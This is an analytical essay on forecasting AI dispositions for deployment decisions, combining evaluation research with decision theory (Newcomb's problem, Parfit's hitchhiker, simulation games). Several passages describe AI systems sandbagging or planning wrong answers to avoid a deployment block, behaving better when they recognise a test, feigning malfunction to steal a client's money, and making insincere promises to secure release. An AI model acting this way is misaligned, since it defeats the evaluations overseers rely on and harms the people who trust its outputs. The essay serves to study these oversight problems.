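# Judging an AI's dispositions by predicting its choices

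## Predicting an AI's choices in order to judge it

Developers of AI models have to decide whether to release a new model before they have seen how it behaves with users. Suppose a company has trained a model that writes and runs software on its customers' computers. The company wants to know whether the model will keep to the permissions a customer gives it, and whether it will ever slip a security hole into the code. No customer has used the model yet, so whether the company releases the model, restricts it or keeps it back, it relies on a forecast of what the model would choose.

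The overseer is the person or body that makes this decision, usually the developer, though it can also be a regulator or a customer. The predictor is whatever produces the forecast, which can be a person, a suite of tests, a simulation or another AI model. Outsiders can also examine the predictor without making the decision themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes one such arrangement. Staff of Transluce, an AI research organisation, are to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to find out how well its internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

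Deployment is the use of an AI on real tasks, as opposed to training or testing. An AI is misaligned if, in deployment, it prefers an action that the overseer does not want. We use "prefers" here without claiming that the AI has an inner life. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an overseer has a problem as soon as a system behaves as if it reasoned strategically, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

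### Disposition, capability and motive

The overseer wants to forecast an AI's disposition, meaning what it would do, or how often it would do it, in a specified kind of situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. The standard example in philosophy is a fragile glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this account, it seems we can find out whether an object has the disposition by bringing about C and watching whether it does M.

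Predicting what an AI would do sometimes doesn't settle what it is disposed to do. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis discussed a live wire with a fast circuit-breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but the breaker cuts the current at the first touch, so nobody is harmed. Lewis called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when tested. Packing material around a glass misleads a tester in a different way, because the glass stays as fragile as before but the packing stops a blow from breaking it. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen reply that such examples leave out part of the condition, since the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without its packing*. An overseer can specify the conditions of a disposition more fully without taking a side in this dispute. "Disposed to respect a customer's restrictions" is incomplete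 until someone adds whether the AI believes the customer is real and whether it expects anyone to check.

A capability is what an AI can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Knowing what an AI can do leaves open what it will choose to do, which also depends on its dispositions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI that leans towards red objects and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, a slight leaning towards red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but it would take a strong leaning if the blue pot held \$200. The AI can compare the two sums equally well in both cases.

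The same authors put the contrast into mathematics. For a capability, the probability of success rises steadily with the level of ability θ:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a propensity, their word for a systematic tendency, more is not always better. An investor with too little aversion to risk is reckless and one with too much never invests. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

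$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - l)) \cdot \sigma(a(u - \theta))$$

Success is now likely only while the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, both of which depend on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of several tendencies. They found that a tendency estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that tendency and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The conditions made prediction easier, because the tasks were easy multiple-choice questions and the experimenters had induced the tendencies themselves. The results may not extend from a preference for red to a readiness to sabotage code.

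A motive is why an AI does what it does, and it is harder to identify. Suppose two models both decline to open a file marked private. One always declines, while the other declines only when it expects a grader, because it learned in training that graders penalise opening the file. The two will behave alike in any test with an evident grader. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) notes that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same observations, so it limits its claims to what a stated test procedure measures. An overseer can often do the same and forecast behaviour without determining the motive, but the forecast is then only as good as the resemblance between the new situations and those already observed. Where they differ, the overseer would need to know the motive to predict what the model will do.

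### What a predictor can work from

People most often predict an AI's choices from its past behaviour, especially in tests. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the reasoning in its simplest form. A company thinks its coding model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. It assumes that a misaligned model would write vulnerable code in 1% of tasks, at random, and that an aligned one never would. The model then completes 1,000 test tasks without writing vulnerable code. A misaligned model would do this with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the odds that the model is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the model misbehaves at the same rate in tests as in use.

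There are several reasons to doubt that assumption for ordinary tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that test suites tend to be too narrow to cover the uses in which a new model might misbehave, that test writers fill them with unusually hard or hostile requests, and that models sometimes recognise them as tests.

A predictor can simulate an AI by running a copy of it on a replica of the task and seeing what it chooses. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in the replies. This method needs no theory of how the model works, since the copy computes exactly what the original would compute from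 the same input. Its weakness is that the replica may differ from the real task. If the replica's file system responds oddly, the copy's choices are evidence of how the AI acts when file systems respond oddly, which may differ from how it acts in the real task.

The remaining option is to ask a model for the forecast, either another AI that has studied the one in question or the AI itself. This takes little effort and can cover situations that nobody can stage, but it adds a second set of dispositions to worry about. An AI's self-report is also one of its outputs, so it may be mistaken or, if the AI is misaligned, strategic.

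### Rates and single choices

A forecast can be right about how often an AI does something and still be wrong about a particular occasion. Williams and colleagues forecast how many times a given misbehaviour will occur per 100,000 conversations. If a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is exactly right, the model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations, but the forecast does not identify which ones. For any single conversation, the best guess is that the model will behave, and that guess is wrong in the 100 conversations that the overseer cares about.

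How much this matters depends on how much harm a single instance can do. If each instance is a rude or careless reply, the overseer needs to know almost nothing beyond the rate. If one instance could destroy a company's records, even a low rate is not very reassuring, and low rates are also hard to establish. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks will pass 1,000 tests in a row about nine times in ten.

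Two models can also have the same average rate of misbehavior but different dispositions. One might misbehave at random in 1 conversation out of 10,000. The other might misbehave every time it meets a rare task that makes up 1 in 10,000 of its conversations. A customer who brings only that task will see the second model misbehave every time. Predicting a single choice therefore requires knowing which of these models is making it and what situation the model is in.

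### Trusting the wrong AI and rejecting the right one

An overseer has to turn the forecast into a verdict, and may mistakenly trust a misaligned AI or reject an aligned one. How often each error occurs depends on the predictor's accuracy (q), which is the probability that its verdict is right, and on the base rate (b), which is the share of AIs that have the unwanted disposition.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 AIs are misaligned, and a predictor is right about 90% of the misaligned AIs and 90% of the aligned ones.

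| | Predictor passes | Predictor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Aligned | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 that pass, 10 are misaligned, or about 1.2%. Of the 180 that the predictor rejects, 90 are aligned, which is half. The same predictor therefore looks excellent to someone who deals only with the AIs that pass, and no better than a coin toss to a developer who wants to know whether the rejection of its model was deserved. In general, the misaligned share of those that pass is

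$$\frac{b(1-q)}{b(1-q) + (1-b)q}$$

The result of this formula depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of AIs are misaligned, about one in 900 of the AIs that pass the same 90% predictor is misaligned, but more than nine in ten of those it rejects are aligned. If half of all AIs are misaligned, a tenth of those that pass are misaligned. Nobody knows the true figure for advanced AI models. Kovařík and colleagues stipulate even odds in their example, and an overseer judging a single model has to treat the base rate as a degree of belief, since there is no population to count.

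Assuming equal accuracy for aligned and misaligned AIs is also a simplification. Kovařík and colleagues note that an aligned AI will sometimes make mistakes, and that an evaluator may overlook the harm a misaligned one does or attribute it to something else. The two accuracies can differ widely under a strict rule. If the overseer rejects any model that writes vulnerable code once in 1,000 tests, an aligned model that does so by accident in one task out of 1,000 on average has about a 63% chance of failing, while a misaligned model that hides its sabotage well enough will pass.

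### When the AI can tell that it is in a test

An AI model may recognise that it is, or may be, in a test, and may choose its action accordingly. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Engineers who load a bridge to see whether it holds don't face this problem, because the purpose of the load doesn't affect the result. Drug trials are a little closer to the AI case. Patients may feel better merely from knowing that they have had a treatment, so researchers don't tell them whether they have had it, but the drug itself acts the same way whether or not they know.

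In a familiar example from the car industry, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of the model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The software detected the test from simple inputs. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice, which lists them as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure, all of which tracked the official test procedure.

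The measurements were accurate for cars in the laboratory, and a thousand more taken there would have given the same result. The EPA responded by changing the test conditions. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory testing and would add evaluations to look for such software.

An AI could learn to behave differently under test even if nobody builds a cheat into it, as engineers did with the Volkswagen software. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a research team bred digital organisms by simulated evolution. The team wanted to remove the organisms that multiplied fast, so it checked their rate of multiplication in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. This happened without anyone intending it or any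 organism planning it, because selection favoured whatever passed the check.

A language model can state in its written reasoning that it recognises a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a task where, according to the documents it was given, a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to submit some wrong ones. It then reconsidered because the task looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct answers. An overseer who saw only the answers would have judged the model honest. The reasoning does not show what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

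The calculation with 1,000 clean tests fails if a misaligned model can recognise every test and has goals that concern only what happens in deployment. Such a model will behave well in all 1,000 tests, so a clean record is as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one, and the odds stay even. A misaligned model that cannot distinguish tests from real tasks may reveal its misalignment in a test, or it may behave well in deployment too in case it is still being tested.

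Recent experiments suggest that AI models behave differently when a cue indicates that they may be watched or tested, though the size of the effect varies. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports a study in which ten models, most of them well behind the current leaders, had to follow rules that went against values such as sympathy. The models followed the rules more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points, when a cue indicated that someone might monitor their answers. In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task in which models tend to cheat, stating that it belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1,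 fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, very obvious trap.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect tests to flatter models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and true and false statements of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from the same study for a test of whether models heed warnings. When a model guessed this purpose, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its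 material, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it took the warnings for the planted instructions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample. peralice's added line may fit the same pattern, since it told the model that its behaviour was being measured as well as that it was in a benchmark.

An overseer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking down every test result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that the error may lead developers to either overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

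Attempts to judge an AI by predicting its choices differ in what the predictor is, what information it has, which errors it makes and how often, and what the AI knows about it. A philosopher can stipulate that the predictor is almost never wrong and that the agent knows this, but a company preparing to release a model is unsure how accurate its predictor is and whether the model has noticed it.

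## Being judged by a predictor in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Philosophers studied a precise version of this situation decades before companies had AI models to release. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor judges a person by forecasting a single choice, and the person knows this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

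The person sees a transparent box holding \$1,000 and an opaque box holding either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, the predictor examines her and predicts what she will do. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to take both. She knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right. By the time she chooses, nobody can change what the boxes hold.

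| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| She takes both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The split was still close in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

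### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about her payoff. She treats her own act as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor's accuracy is q, the expected values of the two acts are

$$V(\text{one box}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both}) = 1{,}000 + (1-q) \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

Taking one box has the higher value when 2,000,000 × q exceeds 1,001,000, or when q is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth \$900,000 and taking both is worth \$101,000. The threshold is low because the certain \$1,000 is small compared with the million. If the transparent box held \$100,000 instead, the threshold would be 0.55.

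Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her act would cause. Let p be her probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking that box alone is worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by \$1,000 for every value of p, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Even if the predictor is so accurate that she expects the opaque box to be empty, she would rather leave with \$1,000 than with nothing. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who stands behind the boxes, can see into the opaque one, and would want her to take both whatever he saw there.

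People who take one box reply that they end up richer. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) calculates that with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes get \$11,000 on average, while those who take one get \$990,000. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards people for being of a certain kind, and that each of the millionaires could have had another \$1,000 by taking both boxes.

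### What the predictor would have to be

Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor that was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that the two theories conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%, so it makes sense to ask how somebody could build a mediocre predictor by ordinary means.

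Neal's predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines people without altering how they think, and it fills the boxes before they start to deliberate. They can then deliberate for as long as they like. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. The hardest condition is that, given her choice, nothing else the participant knows about herself should make her think the predictor is more or less likely to be right about her than about anyone else.

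Neal shows that a scenario can easily break this condition. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle with 99% accuracy asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both.

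A predictor can satisfy the condition by sorting people into categories whose significance they don't know, such as ranges of brain volume. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to one in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, it correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it has to forecast one box for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each, far above the threshold.

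Collecting the data would take some deceit. People may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with a million dollars at stake, so the predictor must first persuade a sample of people that it is already accurate, and then watch what they do. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky did something like this in 1992, with only about a dollar at stake. They falsely told 40 participants that a program had forecast their choice from several dozen earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have forecast the choices from the earlier answers with about 70% accuracy. Neal cautions that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

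Neal would take both boxes against a predictor of this sort. He compares the choice to a well-known imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case, even though smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. He argues that some mixture of upbringing, education and genes similarly leads to both the participant's choice and the prediction, and she can't change that mixture by leaving \$1,000 behind.

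He also offers a variant to weaken the objection that two-boxers end up poorer. In it, the predictor forecasts that everyone will do what most people in the population do. Participants know that the population splits 80 to 20, but not which way. A participant who considers herself typical should think it 80% likely that she is choosing with the majority, so evidential decision theory again favours taking one box. But the opaque box holds the same sum for everyone, so people who take both boxes always leave with \$1,000 more than people who take one.

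The variant shows that a person can expect to be rich without ending up richer than the others. Whether it answers the one-boxer in the original problem is less clear, because there the predictor tells individuals apart and pays them accordingly. Neal quotes a more direct reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that once a person knows the common cause, her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so she faces a different problem and may rationally choose differently.

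### A predictor that runs a copy

A predictor will not reach 99.99% accuracy by sorting people into categories. Neal thinks it would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail, down to whether a stray memory surfaces while she deliberates. In an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) concluded that if a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind is itself conscious, as functionalists believe, the person in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

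This changes what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is either one, and wants the original to get the money in both cases. If she is the original, taking one box costs \$1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so taking one box gains \$1,000,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) = 499{,}500$$

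and the two theories agree. The result depends on the simulation's concern for the original. If she would stop caring about the original on the supposition that she was the simulation, she should choose as though she were the original, and the old disagreement returns.

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being this closely, since quantum physics forbids a perfect copy and some people's choices may depend on tiny details. An AI is much easier to simulate because a predictor can copy a program exactly. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, the predictor can run the copy first on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast. Neal treats the AI case as a separate problem and leaves open whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human.

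### Parfit's hitchhiker

The predictor in Newcomb's problem hands out money for no evident reason, but in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the predictor has an ordinary motive, which is to be paid. A man is stranded in the desert without cash, and a driver offers to take him to town if he promises to pay on arrival. Nothing will force the man to keep his promise once he is there, so the driver studies him and gives him the lift only if he predicts that the man will pay.

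Let the rescue be worth V to the hitchhiker and the payment c, and let the driver be right with probability q about people who would pay and people who wouldn't. A man disposed to pay gets the lift with probability q and then hands over c, so he can expect q(V − c). A man disposed to refuse gets the lift only when the driver misjudges him, and he keeps everything, so he can expect (1 − q)V. It is better to be disposed to pay when

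$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{V}{V-c}$$

The left side is the odds that the driver is right, and the right side grows as the price approaches the value of the rescue. Solving for q gives a threshold of V/(2V − c).

| Payment as a share of V | Driver's accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.503 |
| 10% | 0.526 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.909 |
| 99% | 0.990 |

A poor judge of character can therefore make honesty the better policy as long as he asks for little. In Topper's version, the hitchhiker counts being left in the desert as a loss of \$1,000,000, the driver wants \$1,000, and the driver detects lies 70% of the time. A man who would refuse to pay can expect to lose \$700,000, and a man who would pay, \$300,700. At the same accuracy, the driver could raise his price to about 57% of the value of the rescue before the man who would refuse did better.

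### The advantageous disposition and the rational act

Now suppose the hitchhiker has reached town. Paying would cost him \$1,000 and gain him nothing, since the driver cannot take him back to the desert. Causal decision theory tells him to refuse. So does evidential decision theory, at least in its usual form, because he already knows that the driver rescued him, and paying would give him no further evidence of a good outcome. The case resembles a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Neal reports that supporters of both theories widely accept that taking both boxes is rational in that problem.

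It seems, then, that a man can benefit from being disposed to do something he will have no reason to do. Many philosophers accept this, and judge the disposition by what happens when the driver looks at him and the act by what it achieves in town. Simon Burgess similarly separates the stages of Newcomb's problem. He argues that people should commit themselves to taking one box before the predictor has finished examining them, but that those who reach the boxes uncommitted should take both.

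On this view the hitchhiker has a practical problem. He can foresee in the desert that he will refuse to pay in town, so he would like to commit himself in advance. With Topper's figures he should be willing to spend almost \$699,000 on a device that visibly forced him to pay, because the driver would then be sure to rescue him and he would lose only the \$1,000 fare instead of an expected \$700,000. But he may have no such device, and he can't become someone who pays just by sincerely wishing to be.

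Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced, denies that the two questions have different answers. It tells the agent to ask which output of his way of deciding would have the best results, counting every place in the world where that way of deciding makes a difference. Topper sets the three theories side by side. Each of them picks the act a with the highest expected utility, but they calculate the probability of an outcome o differently:

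$$P(o \mid a) \qquad P(o \mid do(a)) \qquad P(o \mid do(f(x)=a))$$

The first expression is evidential decision theory's, and it conditions on the act as on any other evidence. In causal decision theory's expression, do(a) means setting the act to a by an outside intervention, which changes the act's effects but not its causes. The last expression is functional decision theory's, and it sets the output that the agent's decision procedure f gives for problem x. If the driver's forecast depends on that procedure, the forecast changes too.

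An agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box, because the predictor examined the same decision procedure he is now using. He also pays the driver. In town, he reasons that if his procedure led him to refuse at this point, the driver would probably have left him in the desert. He doesn't need a way to commit himself to paying in advance, since he expects to keep thinking that paying is best.

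Critics find this reasoning hard to accept once the man is in town. He knows the driver didn't abandon him, so they ask why he should still act to lower the chance of being abandoned. Topper's response is to let populations of agents compete in a simulated evolution and see which prosper. But if agents who pay became more common, that would show only that the disposition to pay is advantageous, which the critics already grant. They deny that paying is rational, and comparing winnings can't settle that unless both sides first agree that a rational act is whatever the most successful kind of agent does.

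The theory also has a central unsolved problem. To apply it, an agent must know which things in the world depend on his decision procedure, and Topper concedes that nobody has a method for finding this out from raw data. An exact copy of the agent clearly depends on it. It is less clear whether the driver does, since he may be reacting to a nervous manner that has nothing to do with how the hitchhiker reasons about debts. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that an agent's "logical control" over something should drop sharply as that thing becomes less like him, but they leave open how this would work.

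### When the agent under judgement is an AI

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an AI applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either a superb judge of character or able to read the AI's source code. Suppose the AI learns by occasionally trying an action at random. A random theft may go well, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. The AI would then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But stealing regularly would not be, because the interviewer would foresee it and hire someone else. An AI's own experience may therefore mislead it about the value of a trustworthy disposition.

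Developers do not usually write a decision theory into an AI. They often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the AI tries actions and learns to favour those that score well. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory such an agent will appear to follow. In his model, an overseer watches the agent act and scores it by estimating how good the outcome is. The agent chooses the action it expects to score best. Both need a decision theory, the overseer to estimate the value of an action and the agent to choose actions in pursuit of the score.

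Oesterheld finds that whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's matters depends on what the overseer looks at. Suppose first that an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made. The overseer then bases the score on the money, whatever its own decision theory. An agent that reasons causally will take both boxes to get the extra \$1,000, and an agent that reasons evidentially will take one.

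Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and has to base the score on the action alone. If the overseer estimates evidentially, it will give a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even an agent that reasons causally will then take one box, because its action causes its score. If the overseer estimates causally, taking both boxes always scores 1,000 more, so either kind of agent will take both.

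| What the overseer sees | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Agent follows its own theory | Agent follows its own theory |
| Only the action | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |

A causal overseer who sees only the action has to choose between scoring the agent accurately and training the behaviour she wants. She agrees that an agent which has just taken both boxes has probably ended up with \$1,000, so the evidential figure is her most accurate estimate of the agent's payoff. But if she scores on that basis, she will train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

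The result means that knowing how an AI reasons may not be enough to forecast its choices, and may not even be necessary. If its training rewarded actions without regard to observed results, the forecaster should study the people or programs that gave the rewards. But the model covers only a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation and cares about nothing but its score, and Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms.

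He does allow the "action" to be a whole policy, which can change whether an overseer favours paying in the hitchhiker case. Causal and evidential overseers will both score handing over money in town as a waste if they evaluate that act separately. But if they evaluate a policy that the agent adopts before the driver looks at the agent, both will favour paying when the driver is accurate enough, because the policy helps to cause the rescue.

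### Could people strike a bargain with an AI?

Some people hope that the hitchhiker's logic could protect humanity from an AI that doesn't care about people. The AI wants its developers to release it, so it promises to leave people some share of whatever it later gains if they do. The developers are in the position of the driver, and the AI is in the position of the hitchhiker. It would have to keep its promise after its release, when people might no longer be able to make it do anything.

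Soares argues that decision theories such as his own do not make an indifferent AI generous. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an AI would not keep such a bargain. This is consistent with the theory they invented, under which hitchhikers should pay, because the theory recommends paying only where it serves the agent's own goals. Topper's examples support this.

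One of them is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In Topper's version, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. Two identical agents following functional decision theory cooperate, since each knows that the other will do the same. The same agent betrays an opponent that reasons causally. With these payoffs, it cooperates only if there is more than a 75% chance that the opponent's choice will match its own, and never out of regard for the other player.

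The released AI is in a similar position. It has a reason to keep its promise only if the developers' decision to release it depended on whether it would. If they released it because a competitor was about to release another model, or because the promise sounded convincing, an AI disposed to break the promise would have been released too. In that case, under functional decision theory, as under the other theories, the AI should break its promise and keep everything.

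So a great deal turns on how well people can read the AI, and here the assumption of equal accuracy hides something. Let k be the probability that developers release an AI that would keep its promise, and d the probability that they release one that would break it. Keeping promises is the better disposition for the AI when

$$\frac{k}{d} > \frac{V}{V-c}$$

where V is what release is worth to it and c is the share it has promised. If the developers release 95% of promise-keepers and 94% of promise-breakers, the AI has reason to keep its word only if the share is below about 1%. If deceitful AIs pass exactly as often as honest ones, no share is small enough. The developers could be right about 95% of the honest AIs and still have given none of them a reason to be honest.

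Defenders of bargaining can answer that people should ask for very little. A hundredth of what a powerful AI gains might be more than humanity has ever had, and if people asked for that share, a judge equally accurate about sincere and insincere promises would need to be right only 50.3% of the time. This seems to me their best argument, and it refutes the claim that only near-perfect mind-readers can bargain. But the developers would still have to do better than chance at telling sincere promises from insincere ones, and an AI making an insincere promise may be far more skilled at persuasion than they are.

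An AI is arguably easier to inspect than a hitchhiker. Topper notes that software agents with access to each other's source code could predict each other by analysing the code or running it, and developers can copy their own model as often as they like. But developers need to forecast what the AI will do once it is powerful and people can no longer stop it. Running a copy helps only if they can put it in a replica of that situation that it believes is real. Reading the answer directly from the model's inner workings would avoid the need for a replica, but anyone who could do that reliably could use the same skill to find, or perhaps build, an AI that didn't need a bargain.

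The AI might help people predict its choices, since an agent that expects to meet a driver has a reason to become trustworthy and to make this easy to see. Oesterheld mentions arguments that agents following either evidential or causal decision theory would choose to modify themselves into something slightly different. But an AI that benefits from being readable and honest would benefit more from only seeming so, if it could manage that. To check the modification, people would need the same ability to read the AI that they lacked at the start.

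A judge accurate enough to give an AI a good reason to be honest may still not be accurate enough to be safe. A driver who is right 70% of the time gives hitchhikers a good reason to be honest, and when he wrongly trusts one he loses \$1,000 and some petrol. Developers with the same accuracy would release 30% of the AIs that intended to break their promise, and they might not get a second chance. The condition on k and d describes the AI's incentives, but training may give an AI the wrong disposition whether or not that disposition benefits it.

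A more modest bargain would avoid most of these problems by exchanging things in stages. If the developers give the AI a little freedom at a time, and continue only while it keeps its side of the bargain, then even an AI that reasons causally has a reason to cooperate, because it wants the next instalment. Reputation works this way in repeated games, and the developers don't need insight into the AI's mind. The arrangement lasts as long as people can withhold something that the AI wants and cannot take for itself.

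## A client who can simulate an AI before trusting it

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can examine everyone who asks for a lift for free. An overseer who has to pay for a forecast may skip it, and the AI's supplier can exploit that. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) work out what happens when both sides know this. The overseer in their example is a client called Alice, who can choose whether to pay for a simulation of the AI.

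Alice has \$100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A firm called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of \$50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, which means pretending to malfunction while it moves all \$150,000 to Bobble. Alice can trust the AI or walk out.

Bobble later shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can then pay a programmer \$7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The simulation shows exactly what the AI will do with her money. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. Alice then trusts the AI if it cooperated in the simulation and walks out if it defected. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's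 first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, the two sides never do business. Alice loses four times as much from a theft as she gains from an honest AI, so she will trust blindly only if she thinks the chance of defection is below 20%. If she did trust, Bobble would make six times as much by defecting as by staying honest. Alice expects this, so she walks out. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

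### Why a perfect simulation doesn't end the cheating

The option to simulate does not make Bobble reliably honest, because both sides are unpredictable in the cooperative equilibrium. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, since an AI that defects would earn Bobble nothing. But then Alice would be paying \$7,000 each time to learn what she already knew, and she would do better to skip the simulation. Once she skipped it, Bobble would do better to defect.

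Let d be the probability that Bobble's AI defects. Alice will sometimes simulate and sometimes trust blindly only if the two are worth the same to her:

$$25(1-d) - 7 = 25(1-d) - 100d$$

The profit from an honest AI appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 100d = 7, so d is 7%. At that rate, the simulation prevents \$7,000 of expected theft, which equals its cost.

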